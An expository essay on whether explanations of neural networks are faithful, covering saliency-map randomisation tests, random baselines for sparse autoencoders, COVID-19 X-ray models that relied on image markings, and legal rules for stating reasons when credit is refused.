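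The paper's most worrying example is medical. The researchers trained a network to estimate children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and made a guided backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then randomised every weight and made the map again. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable. A radiologist who saw bones highlighted in the first map might reasonably think the network had learned something about bones, but a network with random weights produced nearly the same highlights.

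### Why a failing map looks convincing

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the maps from the failing methods look a lot like the output of an edge detector. They worked out how this can happen in a very small network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. Nine placements of the filter cover each pixel, and each placement puts a different filter weight on it. The gradient at the pixel is the sum of those weights for the placements that gave a positive response. In an evenly lit patch all nine responses are equal, so the gradient is either the sum of all nine weights or zero, and the map is flat there. At an edge, some placements respond and others don't, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up, even if the filter is untrained.

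That calculation applies to the ordinary gradient, which passed the test in larger networks, so it can't fully explain why guided backpropagation failed. In 2018, Weili Nie and colleagues gave a more direct explanation by showing that, under certain conditions, guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image even in a network with random weights.

Gradient × input keeps the outline for a simpler reason. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so its score is zero whatever the gradient is. Handwritten digits in the standard dataset are white on black, so even a gradient of pure noise would give a map in the shape of the digit.

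An edge map of a bird looks like a good explanation because most of the edges in the photograph belong to the bird, and the viewer already expects the bird to matter. For the toy X-ray model, an edge map would trace both the ribs and the metal tag, whichever the model relied on, and a radiologist would probably notice the ribs.

### Objections to the tests

Critics have argued that the results depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld built images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, and compared both with a random network. Guided backpropagation now passed, because its maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and differed from the random network's map. In an ordinary photograph with one main object, a faithful map and an edge map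 may both outline that object, so a small difference between them is weak evidence against the method.

This shows that Adebayo and colleagues went too far when they called some methods independent of the model. It is a weaker defence of using guided backpropagation in practice, because most people apply heat maps to ordinary images. The map of the bone X-ray would still be the same if the network had learned nothing.

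The results also depend on the similarity measure. Integrated gradients looks insensitive to the weights when signs are ignored, but when they are included, the correlation falls to zero almost as soon as randomisation begins. On Inception v3, one of the structural measures gave Grad-CAM about as high a similarity after randomisation as guided backpropagation, yet the paper counts Grad-CAM as passing.

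Binder and colleagues raised a different objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). Randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers unchanged until late in the process. Parts of the network with strong activity will probably still contribute strongly to the output after the layers above them are randomised, so a faithful map should stay somewhat similar. A method that produces noisy maps can get a better result because one noisy pattern doesn't resemble another. Plain gradients are noisy, so this may have helped them pass. Hedström and colleagues proposed repairs in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2024), such as averaging out the noise before comparing maps.

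These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. They are weaker as a defence of a map that looks the same after every layer has been randomised, because no trained layers remain to explain the resemblance. The test works best for ruling out methods in extreme cases like this one.

Passing the randomisation test is necessary for faithfulness, at least on images where the trained and random networks respond to different things, but it isn't sufficient. A program that used a network's weights to generate random dots would pass easily. Some serious methods would also pass despite missing the learned rule. In the toy X-ray example, a gradient map can overlook a very clear tag and still change completely under randomisation.

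Researchers don't always keep to this limit. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to heat maps from a newer kind of image classifier and finds low similarity between the maps from before and after randomisation. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but the result shows only that the maps depend on the model's weights.

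### How sparse autoencoders work

In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied the same logic to a popular tool for explaining language models. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. People would like to read concepts off this list, but the individual numbers, or neurons, rarely match one concept each. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. This is possibly because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which can work if only a few concepts are present at a time.

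A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to undo the mixing. It approximates the list of numbers x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a fixed baseline. Each d is a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and each f is how active that feature is on the current word. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, calculates the f's from x. The other half, the decoder, holds the directions and rebuilds x from them. Training minimises

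(error in rebuilding x)² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Since the f's can't be negative, the second term pushes most of them to zero. Later versions often fix the number of active features instead. Bricken and colleagues split the activity of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences.

Naming thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers usually automate the task. A language model processes passages where a feature is active and generates a description of the feature. A language model then uses that description to predict where else the feature will be active. If the predictions are accurate, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

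Bricken and colleagues recognised from the start that the features could reflect the text rather than the model. So they shuffled the entries within each of their model's weight matrices and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting features responded to a single word, such as "file" or "nature". The researchers couldn't make much sense of the others, and concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure.

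### Features from untrained language models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated this control on much larger models, using automatic scores. They took Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared each trained model with three untrained or randomised versions. The first had the weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones. The third was like the second but kept the trained model's initial representation of each word. They scored 100 features for each autoencoder.

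The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model, but the randomised versions scored noticeably lower in the smallest. In a control, a trained model received fresh random noise in place of every word, so a repeated word had a different input each time it appeared. The control's scores were close to chance.

The control helps explain the result. Even in an untrained network, the word "trainers" produces similar activity each time it appears, and an autoencoder can detect that. In the examples the paper prints for nine sample features from the randomised versions, each feature responds to one word or fragment, such as "papers", "Fest" or "small". To test this more generally, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different words. The spread grows in later layers of the trained models but mostly stays low in the randomised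 ones. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different words and still matched their descriptions.

Many readers compared the result to a well-known 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance. Some commenters on the GreaterWrong forum thought the comparison overblown. They blamed the scoring method for the result, since a feature that responds to one word is the easiest kind to describe and predict. One cited a trained model's feature that tracks a word's position in the text, and argued that no random network would produce it.

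The commenters are probably right about the cause, and Heap and colleagues agree that autoencoders can find more in trained models than in random ones. But researchers had been using high scores as evidence that an autoencoder had found something the model learned, and these results weaken that evidence. Even for features that respond to a single word, the descriptions aren't always good. In one randomised model, a feature's top examples all contain "Stark", as in Tony Stark, but its description is about people or entities with authority over something.

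### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the trained language model unchanged and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined which words activated each feature. A third "soft-frozen" version let each decoder direction move a limited distance from its random starting point.

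The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The first column is the share of variation in the model's activity that the autoencoder reconstructs. The second is how accurately the single best feature detects a concept such as sentiment, with 0.5 being the score for guessing. The third measures how well edits change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without disturbing others.

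| Autoencoder | Rebuilding | Detecting a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's summary says the random baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 comes from the random decoder, which did badly at editing, and the 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen baseline, which did badly at detection. In the paper's own tests, over two language models and three layers, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on rebuilding, 21 of 30 on detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

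The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can turn until its similarity to that feature is 0.6, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The limit allows a lot of learning, and the encoder can learn as well, so it isn't surprising that this version's interpretability score of about 0.88 was close to the trained version's 0.90. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

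A separate experiment in the paper gives stronger evidence that good scores can mislead. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variation in that activity. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the best recovered 43%. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found a related problem when training data and computing power were limited. Reconstruction quality seemed to have levelled off, but autoencoders trained from different random starts had directions hardly more alike than random ones.

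Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not of the whole approach, and recommend reporting random baselines alongside every new design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same recommendation for every method that explains a network. This often takes little extra work. If a result from the trained network beats the results from all 20 randomised copies, the probability of that happening by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The paper calls this a low bar, because a trained network can have several parts that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Two researchers could then find incompatible explanations of the same network that both beat every random copy.

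## X-ray models that relied on markings instead of disease

A heat map can pass the randomisation tests and still not help anyone find out whether a model has learned the wrong rule. The pandemic produced a real test case for heat maps, which closely resembled the toy X-ray classifier. In 2020, dozens of studies reported neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks in the same way and concluded that most of the networks' performance came from differences in how the images had been made.

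The models relied on markings because of how their training data was assembled. Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients existed, so researchers took them from an online collection that consisted largely of figures cropped from scientific papers. They took X-rays of other patients from an older archive at a single US hospital. DeGrave and colleagues did the same, with 408 images from the collection and 112,120 from the archive. All the positive images and almost none of the negative ones came from the collection, so any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering, predicted the label even better than the metal tag did in the toy example.

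*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* had reported a similar problem in 2018. A network trained on pooled X-rays from two hospital systems scored 0.931 on new images from those systems, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.805 and 0.733 within each system separately, and 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the two systems, so the network could raise its pooled score a lot by recognising which system an X-ray came from. A rule that ranked patients only by how common pneumonia was in their hospital system scored 0.861 on the pooled data.

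### Familiar and new hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on two datasets. They tested each network on held-out images from its own sources and on images from the other dataset.

| Training images | Score on familiar sources | Score on new hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| US archive and published figures | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two collections from one Spanish region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network's advantage over guessing fell by about half, from 0.492 to 0.26, and the second network's fell by about 60%.

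The negative images in the Spanish data came from one hospital, and the positive ones came from several, at a later date. The researchers had expected this data to cause fewer problems because one team had published both collections and all the images came from the same region. Hospitals took 58% of the images in the positive collection from front to back, a view they often use for sicker patients, compared with 5% in the negative collection. A rule based only on the view would score about 0.77 on these images. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advised every hospital in a study to collect both positive and negative images.

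A network's score can drop at new hospitals for reasons other than spurious cues. The networks may have been too complex for the data, although simpler ones had equally large drops. The task may also have changed. Doctors tend to publish X-rays with obvious signs of disease, whereas the Spanish patients counted as positive because of a laboratory test, and some may have had normal-looking lungs. When DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19, the Spanish-trained network's score on the other dataset rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

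The researchers had built these networks themselves, but a published model did badly too. Gichoya (2020), in *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, tested COVID-Net, one of the best-known models, on two large archives of older X-rays. The model wrongly flagged 55.3% of the images in one archive and 23.4% in the other as COVID-19.

These models mainly misled researchers and their readers. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that COVID-Net had reached several hospitals, but DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent", partly because doctors had laboratory tests. A 2021 review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, found no potential clinical use for any of the COVID-19 imaging models it identified.

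A model can perform about as well at new hospitals as at its own. The network in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) scored 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. At the chosen threshold, it found only about half of the infected patients, which suggests that COVID-19 is hard to see on many chest X-rays. If so, a score of 0.99 should have raised suspicion by itself.

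### How the researchers found the cues

To find out what their networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made heat maps with a method called expected gradients. The score of pixel i is the average of

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the network's output, x is the X-ray and x′ is a comparison image. The gradient is measured at points along a straight path from x′ to x. Unlike integrated gradients, which starts from a single blank image, this method averages over many real X-rays of patients without COVID-19.

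The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the markers that label the left or right side of the body, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. In one positive X-ray the brightest regions were the bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out.

A heat map that misses the disease could be inaccurate, or it could accurately show that the model relies on something else. Earlier researchers had found that heat maps for medical classifiers often missed the disease, and had blamed the maps. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that the models were at fault. They took 100 X-rays that a network had classified as negative and replaced the 10% of pixels with the highest scores, using pixels from the average positive image. This changed the output significantly more than replacing the same number of random pixels. It is a fairly weak test,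 since a map could pass it and still get a good deal wrong. As with gradient × input, a white letter on a dark background can also get a high score even if the network is only slightly sensitive to it.

Editing the images gave stronger evidence. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to roughly 50%. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the reported p-value implies that only four of them raised the estimate more than the marker did. The estimate for the positive image fell only from 99.995% to 98.7%, so the network must also have been using something other than the marker in that image.

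The heat maps also highlighted shoulders, which tended to touch the top of the frame in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved the shoulders in a negative patient's image to the top corners, the model's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about 1 in 76,000 to about 1 in 120, although the model still classified the image as negative.

The researchers also trained a pair of image-generating networks, one to make negative X-rays look positive and the other to do the reverse. Each generator was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish real images from altered ones. Training also penalized the generators when converting an image and then converting it back failed to restore the original, which discouraged needless changes. The generators altered the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or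 removed side markers and changed the borders. The original classifiers reliably labeled the altered negatives as positive and the altered positives as negative, so the generators had changed most of what the classifiers relied on. This result doesn't separate the effect of the lungs from that of the markers, because both changed together.

Some spurious cues may also work at new hospitals, so part of the 0.76 may not come from signs of disease either. DeGrave and colleagues give sex and camera view as possible examples, because networks can recognise both very accurately in either dataset. Judging by their counts, neither seems to explain much. Men were somewhat more common among the positive images in both datasets, but labelling every man positive would score only about 0.54 on either. The front-to-back view was more common among the positive images in Spain but less common among those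 in the collection of published figures, so a network that learned to use it on one dataset would do worse on the other. Body position is a better candidate, because it differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets. The paper concludes that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it without measuring how much the lungs contributed.

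### Planting a cue on purpose

Nobody can tell what the COVID-19 networks' heat maps missed without knowing everything the networks learned. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, avoided this problem by adding the cue themselves. Their models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class, such as children before puberty.

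They then checked that each model had really learned to use the cue. If j is the class that had the cue in training, the spurious score is

P( f(x with the cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

or how often adding the cue to a clean image switches the model's answer to that class. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

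The researchers used both kinds of model to measure three properties of an explanation. Known-signal detection is how closely the spurious model's heat map for an image with the cue matches an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The cause-for-concern measure compares the spurious and normal models' maps for the same clean images, to represent someone who has never seen the cue. A high value is bad because it means the spurious model's maps look like a normal model's. The false-alarm measure compares the two models' maps for images that contain the cue. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map for a spurious model, and a high value means the map highlights a cue that the normal model doesn't use.

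The table shows the results for bone age with the hospital tag. Identical maps have a similarity score of 1, the maximum. Adebayo and colleagues call scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image.

| Method | Known cue: spurious model's map against ideal | False alarm: normal model's map against ideal | Unknown cue: the two models' maps for clean images |
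|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model relies on it, but they highlight it only somewhat less when the model ignores it. For dog breeds, the gradient method even scored higher for the model that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that used it (0.71). Guided backpropagation, which barely responded to randomised weights in the earlier tests, was the best at finding a known tag but also gave the most false alarms. This makes sense if the method works partly as an edge detector, because a tag has sharp edges whether or not the model uses it.

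The last column is harder to interpret. For three of the methods, the two models' maps for clean images were only weakly similar, which could be a warning sign. But someone with only one model has no normal model to compare it with, and two normal models trained separately might also produce rather different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown tag, which is probably true for someone with only one model.

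None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. A heat map shows where a model is sensitive, but the blur is a property of the whole background. That blur was artificial, but *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) found that the contrast and sharpness of chest X-rays, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19.

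The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. One of them, TCAV, measures how much a model depends on a concept the user chooses. The user collects images that contain the concept, such as a hospital tag. A simple classifier then finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these images from others, and the TCAV score measures how sensitive the model's prediction of a class is to movement in that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores of the spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps.

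Influence functions rank the training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a test image. For a test image with a tag, the spurious model's top-ranked training images also tended to have tags, which would be a useful clue. But the user has to choose a tagged test image first.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend dog-breed models for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants received an explicit warning about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

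| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, and only when they were warned. The warning didn't change the median ratings of people who saw SmoothGrad heat maps, perhaps because those maps are noisy and tend to highlight a cue in both kinds of model.

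The paper considers this a failure of all three methods when the cue is unknown, but the ratings are slightly more encouraging. People who weren't warned and saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point below the normal one, while people with no explanation rated the two the same. So the explanations may have caused some doubt. But a rating in the middle of the scale probably wouldn't stop a hospital from using a model.

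### Confirming a suspicion and raising one

Heat maps helped expose the COVID-19 networks but did little for the people in this study, mostly because the COVID-19 investigators already knew more. According to the Allen School, DeGrave and colleagues suspected the networks before making any heat maps, because they knew that the positive and negative images came from different places. The networks' drop in performance at new hospitals strengthened that suspicion. The researchers also had plenty of images that contained the cues, and they knew which parts of an X-ray a radiologist examines.

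These are close to the conditions that Adebayo and colleagues recommend. To confirm that a model relies on a visible cue, a user should make heat maps for images that contain the cue and for the class that it accompanied in training. Someone who knows neither the cue nor the class can meet these conditions only by luck. Even then, the false-alarm results mean that a highlighted marker might be irrelevant to the model. The marker swap, unlike the heat map, settles whether the model relies on the marker.

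Heat maps can still help with discovery. DeGrave and colleagues had a general suspicion about differences between sources, but they seem to have formed the hypothesis about shoulders after seeing them highlighted. Janizek told the Allen School that "problems only become clear once you look at many images."

The model's reliance on snow in the experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues was easier to catch, because people can tell that snow isn't part of a wolf without medical training.

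### Signals that people don't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain evidence of an unknown cue even if people can't see it. They used a classifier instead of a person to look for that evidence. For each cue, they used simple pictures of shapes to train 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then judged from a single explanation whether one of the remaining 60 models relied on the cue. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, and a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

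The ranges below cover three cues: a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image.

| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.72–0.83 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Influential training images | 0.80–0.89 | 0.68–0.87 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.74 | 0.57–0.72 |

For clean images of three-dimensional scenes from classes that never had the cue, the classifier still identified the spurious models from their heat maps at least 98% of the time, although the researchers could see nothing unusual in those maps. For similar images of flat shapes, the rate was only 59% to 69%.

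Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the measures that Adebayo and colleagues had used. In a simulation, perfect heat maps scored 1.000 for detecting a known cue and maps of pure noise scored 0.965, so this measure hardly distinguished them. The classifier did distinguish them, with an accuracy of 0.82 for the perfect maps and 0.51 for the noise.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain more information than people get out of them. But the cue was not entirely unknown, because each classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue it was meant to detect. An engineer with one suspicious X-ray model doesn't have such a set of models. Showing that a classifier that learned from some cues can detect a new kind would answer this objection.

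### Testing an explanation in words

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025) try to make the step after the heat map more systematic. In *From Explainable to Explained AI*, they argue that a heat map is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They require an explanation to state in words what a model does and to predict the model's output.

Researchers tested an explanation of a model that estimates risk from microscope slides of colorectal cancer. Based on earlier analyses, they proposed that disorganised tumour tissue and tumour cells growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. They then moved a small window across a slide, gradually bringing one of these features into view. Fat among tumour cells consistently raised the score, as predicted. Healthy glands often raised it too, which contradicted the explanation, and immune cells sometimes raised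 it and sometimes lowered it. Moving the window also pushes other tissue out of view, so these tests isolate a single feature less well than swapping an X-ray marker does.

To compare explanations in bulk, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, a description of each image patch and an explanation to use in predicting whether the risk model's score was high or low. With the detailed explanation, its predictions scored 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. They also scored 0.62 with a much shorter explanation, just that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it. The extra detail sounded more expert but made no measurable difference on these 132 patches, possibly because GPT-4o isn't good enough at reading them.

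Checks like these are still far from routine. *Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs*, a COVID-19 study from March 2026, tested its network at an outside hospital but did not make heat maps or test whether the network relied on markers or borders. The paper acknowledges that its results could therefore reflect differences between data sources.

### Why a faithful explanation can't call a cue spurious

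Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation, free of all these problems, would not mark any cue as spurious, because it describes only the model. The heat maps of the COVID-19 networks highlighted markers and lungs in the same colours, and DeGrave and colleagues could tell the spurious cues from the genuine ones only because they knew about radiology and where the images came from.

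More testing doesn't always supply the missing knowledge. Oh and Jin imagine a cue, such as body position, that accompanies the disease in every population anyone can test. A model that uses position and a model that uses the lungs would then make identical predictions on all the available data, so their test scores couldn't distinguish them. Adding another hospital helps only if the cue doesn't accompany the disease there. One patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would distinguish the models, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. To do either, they must already know what counts as disease and what counts as position.

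A faithful explanation is useful here because it would highlight the shoulders for one model and the lungs for the other, a difference that doesn't appear in the test scores. A radiologist could then object to the first model's reliance on the shoulders.

Oh and Jin also consider a model that diagnoses every possible patient correctly and uses no spurious cue. A faithful explanation of this model still wouldn't show that it reaches its answers in the way the disease produces its signs, because two models can give identical answers through different internal processes. Engineers could restrict training to models that match the known causes of the disease, but they would be supplying that knowledge themselves. This limitation matters most to scientists who want to learn about a disease from a model. A hospital that only wants correct diagnoses could be satisfied with the model.

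The argument depends on people having the relevant knowledge, and experts sometimes classify the same highlighted region differently. DeGrave and colleagues treated the outline of the heart as a probable sign of a shortcut, because radiologists don't routinely use it to assess COVID-19. In 2024, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* also found that heat maps highlighted the edges of the heart, but classified those edges as clinically relevant.

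## Reasons for refusing credit, and measures that disagree about them

The researchers who studied the X-ray models could choose whether to make heat maps, but federal law requires a US lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant why. The applicant rarely learns anything else about the lender's model and can't run it on different facts. If the stated reasons are wrong, the applicant may spend a year paying off a debt that had nothing to do with the refusal.

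### What the law requires

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

In its official interpretation of these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) says the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender with a scoring system can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason, or cite one that the system didn't score. It must disclose the actual reason even when the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". The rule therefore puts faithfulness ahead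 of plausibility. If a lending model had learned to rely on something as irrelevant as the metal tag in the toy X-ray example, an accurate notice would have to name it.

A notice can be very short. The lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The comment doesn't require a specific number of reasons, though it says that more than four are unlikely to help. But a list of the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score doesn't satisfy the Act, because the lender has to explain its own decision.

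The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said the notices are meant to discourage discrimination, since lenders know they must explain themselves, and to help applicants improve their chances and correct mistakes in their records. The circular made no exception for black-box models, so a lender could not defend an inaccurate notice by saying that its model was too complicated to understand. A footnote added that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". This is close to Rudin's argument for interpretable models, but with legal consequences. A second CFPB circular said that a lender couldn't rely on the checklist of reasons in the official sample forms if none of them was accurate.

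Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register, 2025). It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the withdrawal did not affect the Act or the official interpretation. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, but the explicit warning that a post hoc explanation needs validating is no longer in effect. The CFPB has also said that it will cut back enforcement to what the law requires of it.

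A larger change came in 2026, when the CFPB amended the parts of Regulation B on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026). The new rule removed liability for disparate impact, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. It did not change the duty to give reasons for refusing credit. The Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that the changes took effect on July 21. Four organisations have sued to overturn them, and written arguments are due to continue until January 12, 2027.

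Accurate notices probably matter more under the new rule. An applicant who suspects discrimination now has to show that the lender treated them differently on purpose, and the stated reasons may be some of the only evidence they have.

European law has a similar requirement. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a 10-euro-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. She had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken EU data protection law by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the firm had to do in practice.

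In February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22) that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let a person understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release. The firm doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains.

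American and European law both require an account of what the lender or scoring firm actually did, so a plausible but unfaithful explanation breaks the law in either system. An American notice can be a list of factors, whereas a European explanation has to cover how the firm used the data. A bare list conflicts less with trade secrets but leaves more room for argument about what it means.

### Choosing reasons for a black box

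Under the CFPB's comment, a lender can give as reasons the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who narrowly passed or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. This approach suits a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. A black-box model doesn't award separate points, so it is unclear what a new method's results should be similar to.

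Feature attributions can supply the missing points. Several companies have proposed tools that use attributions to write notices. Researchers at Wells Fargo published a detailed procedure, and the bank later sought a patent on it.

Different attribution methods can produce different reasons. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) compared the features that six methods ranked highest for four neural networks that detect malicious software or security flaws in code. The lists differed considerably, and for the network that detects security flaws, every method produced a different top ten.

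To find out which list was best, the researchers deleted the top-ranked features and ran the network again. If c is the class that the network originally predicted and f gives its score for that class, the result for an input x is

DA_k(x) = f(x with its k top-ranked features set to 0), for class c

If those features drove the prediction, the score should fall quickly as k grows. Warnecke and colleagues call the remaining score descriptive accuracy. The name is confusing because a lower value is better, and because the measure is only indirect evidence of descriptive accuracy in the usual sense, as the researchers acknowledge.

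The table gives the area under the curve as more features are deleted, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | Android malware, from app features | Malicious PDFs | Android malware, from raw code | Flaws in source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 |

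SHAP did badly partly because of how it samples. For one harmless app, it gave every feature a score of zero because its random alterations did not change the network's classification. Integrated gradients may have had an advantage on three of the systems, where the researchers deleted features by setting them to zero, because it measures contributions from a baseline such as all zeros. That can't be the whole explanation, since the method also did well on raw code, where the researchers replaced instructions with ones that do nothing.

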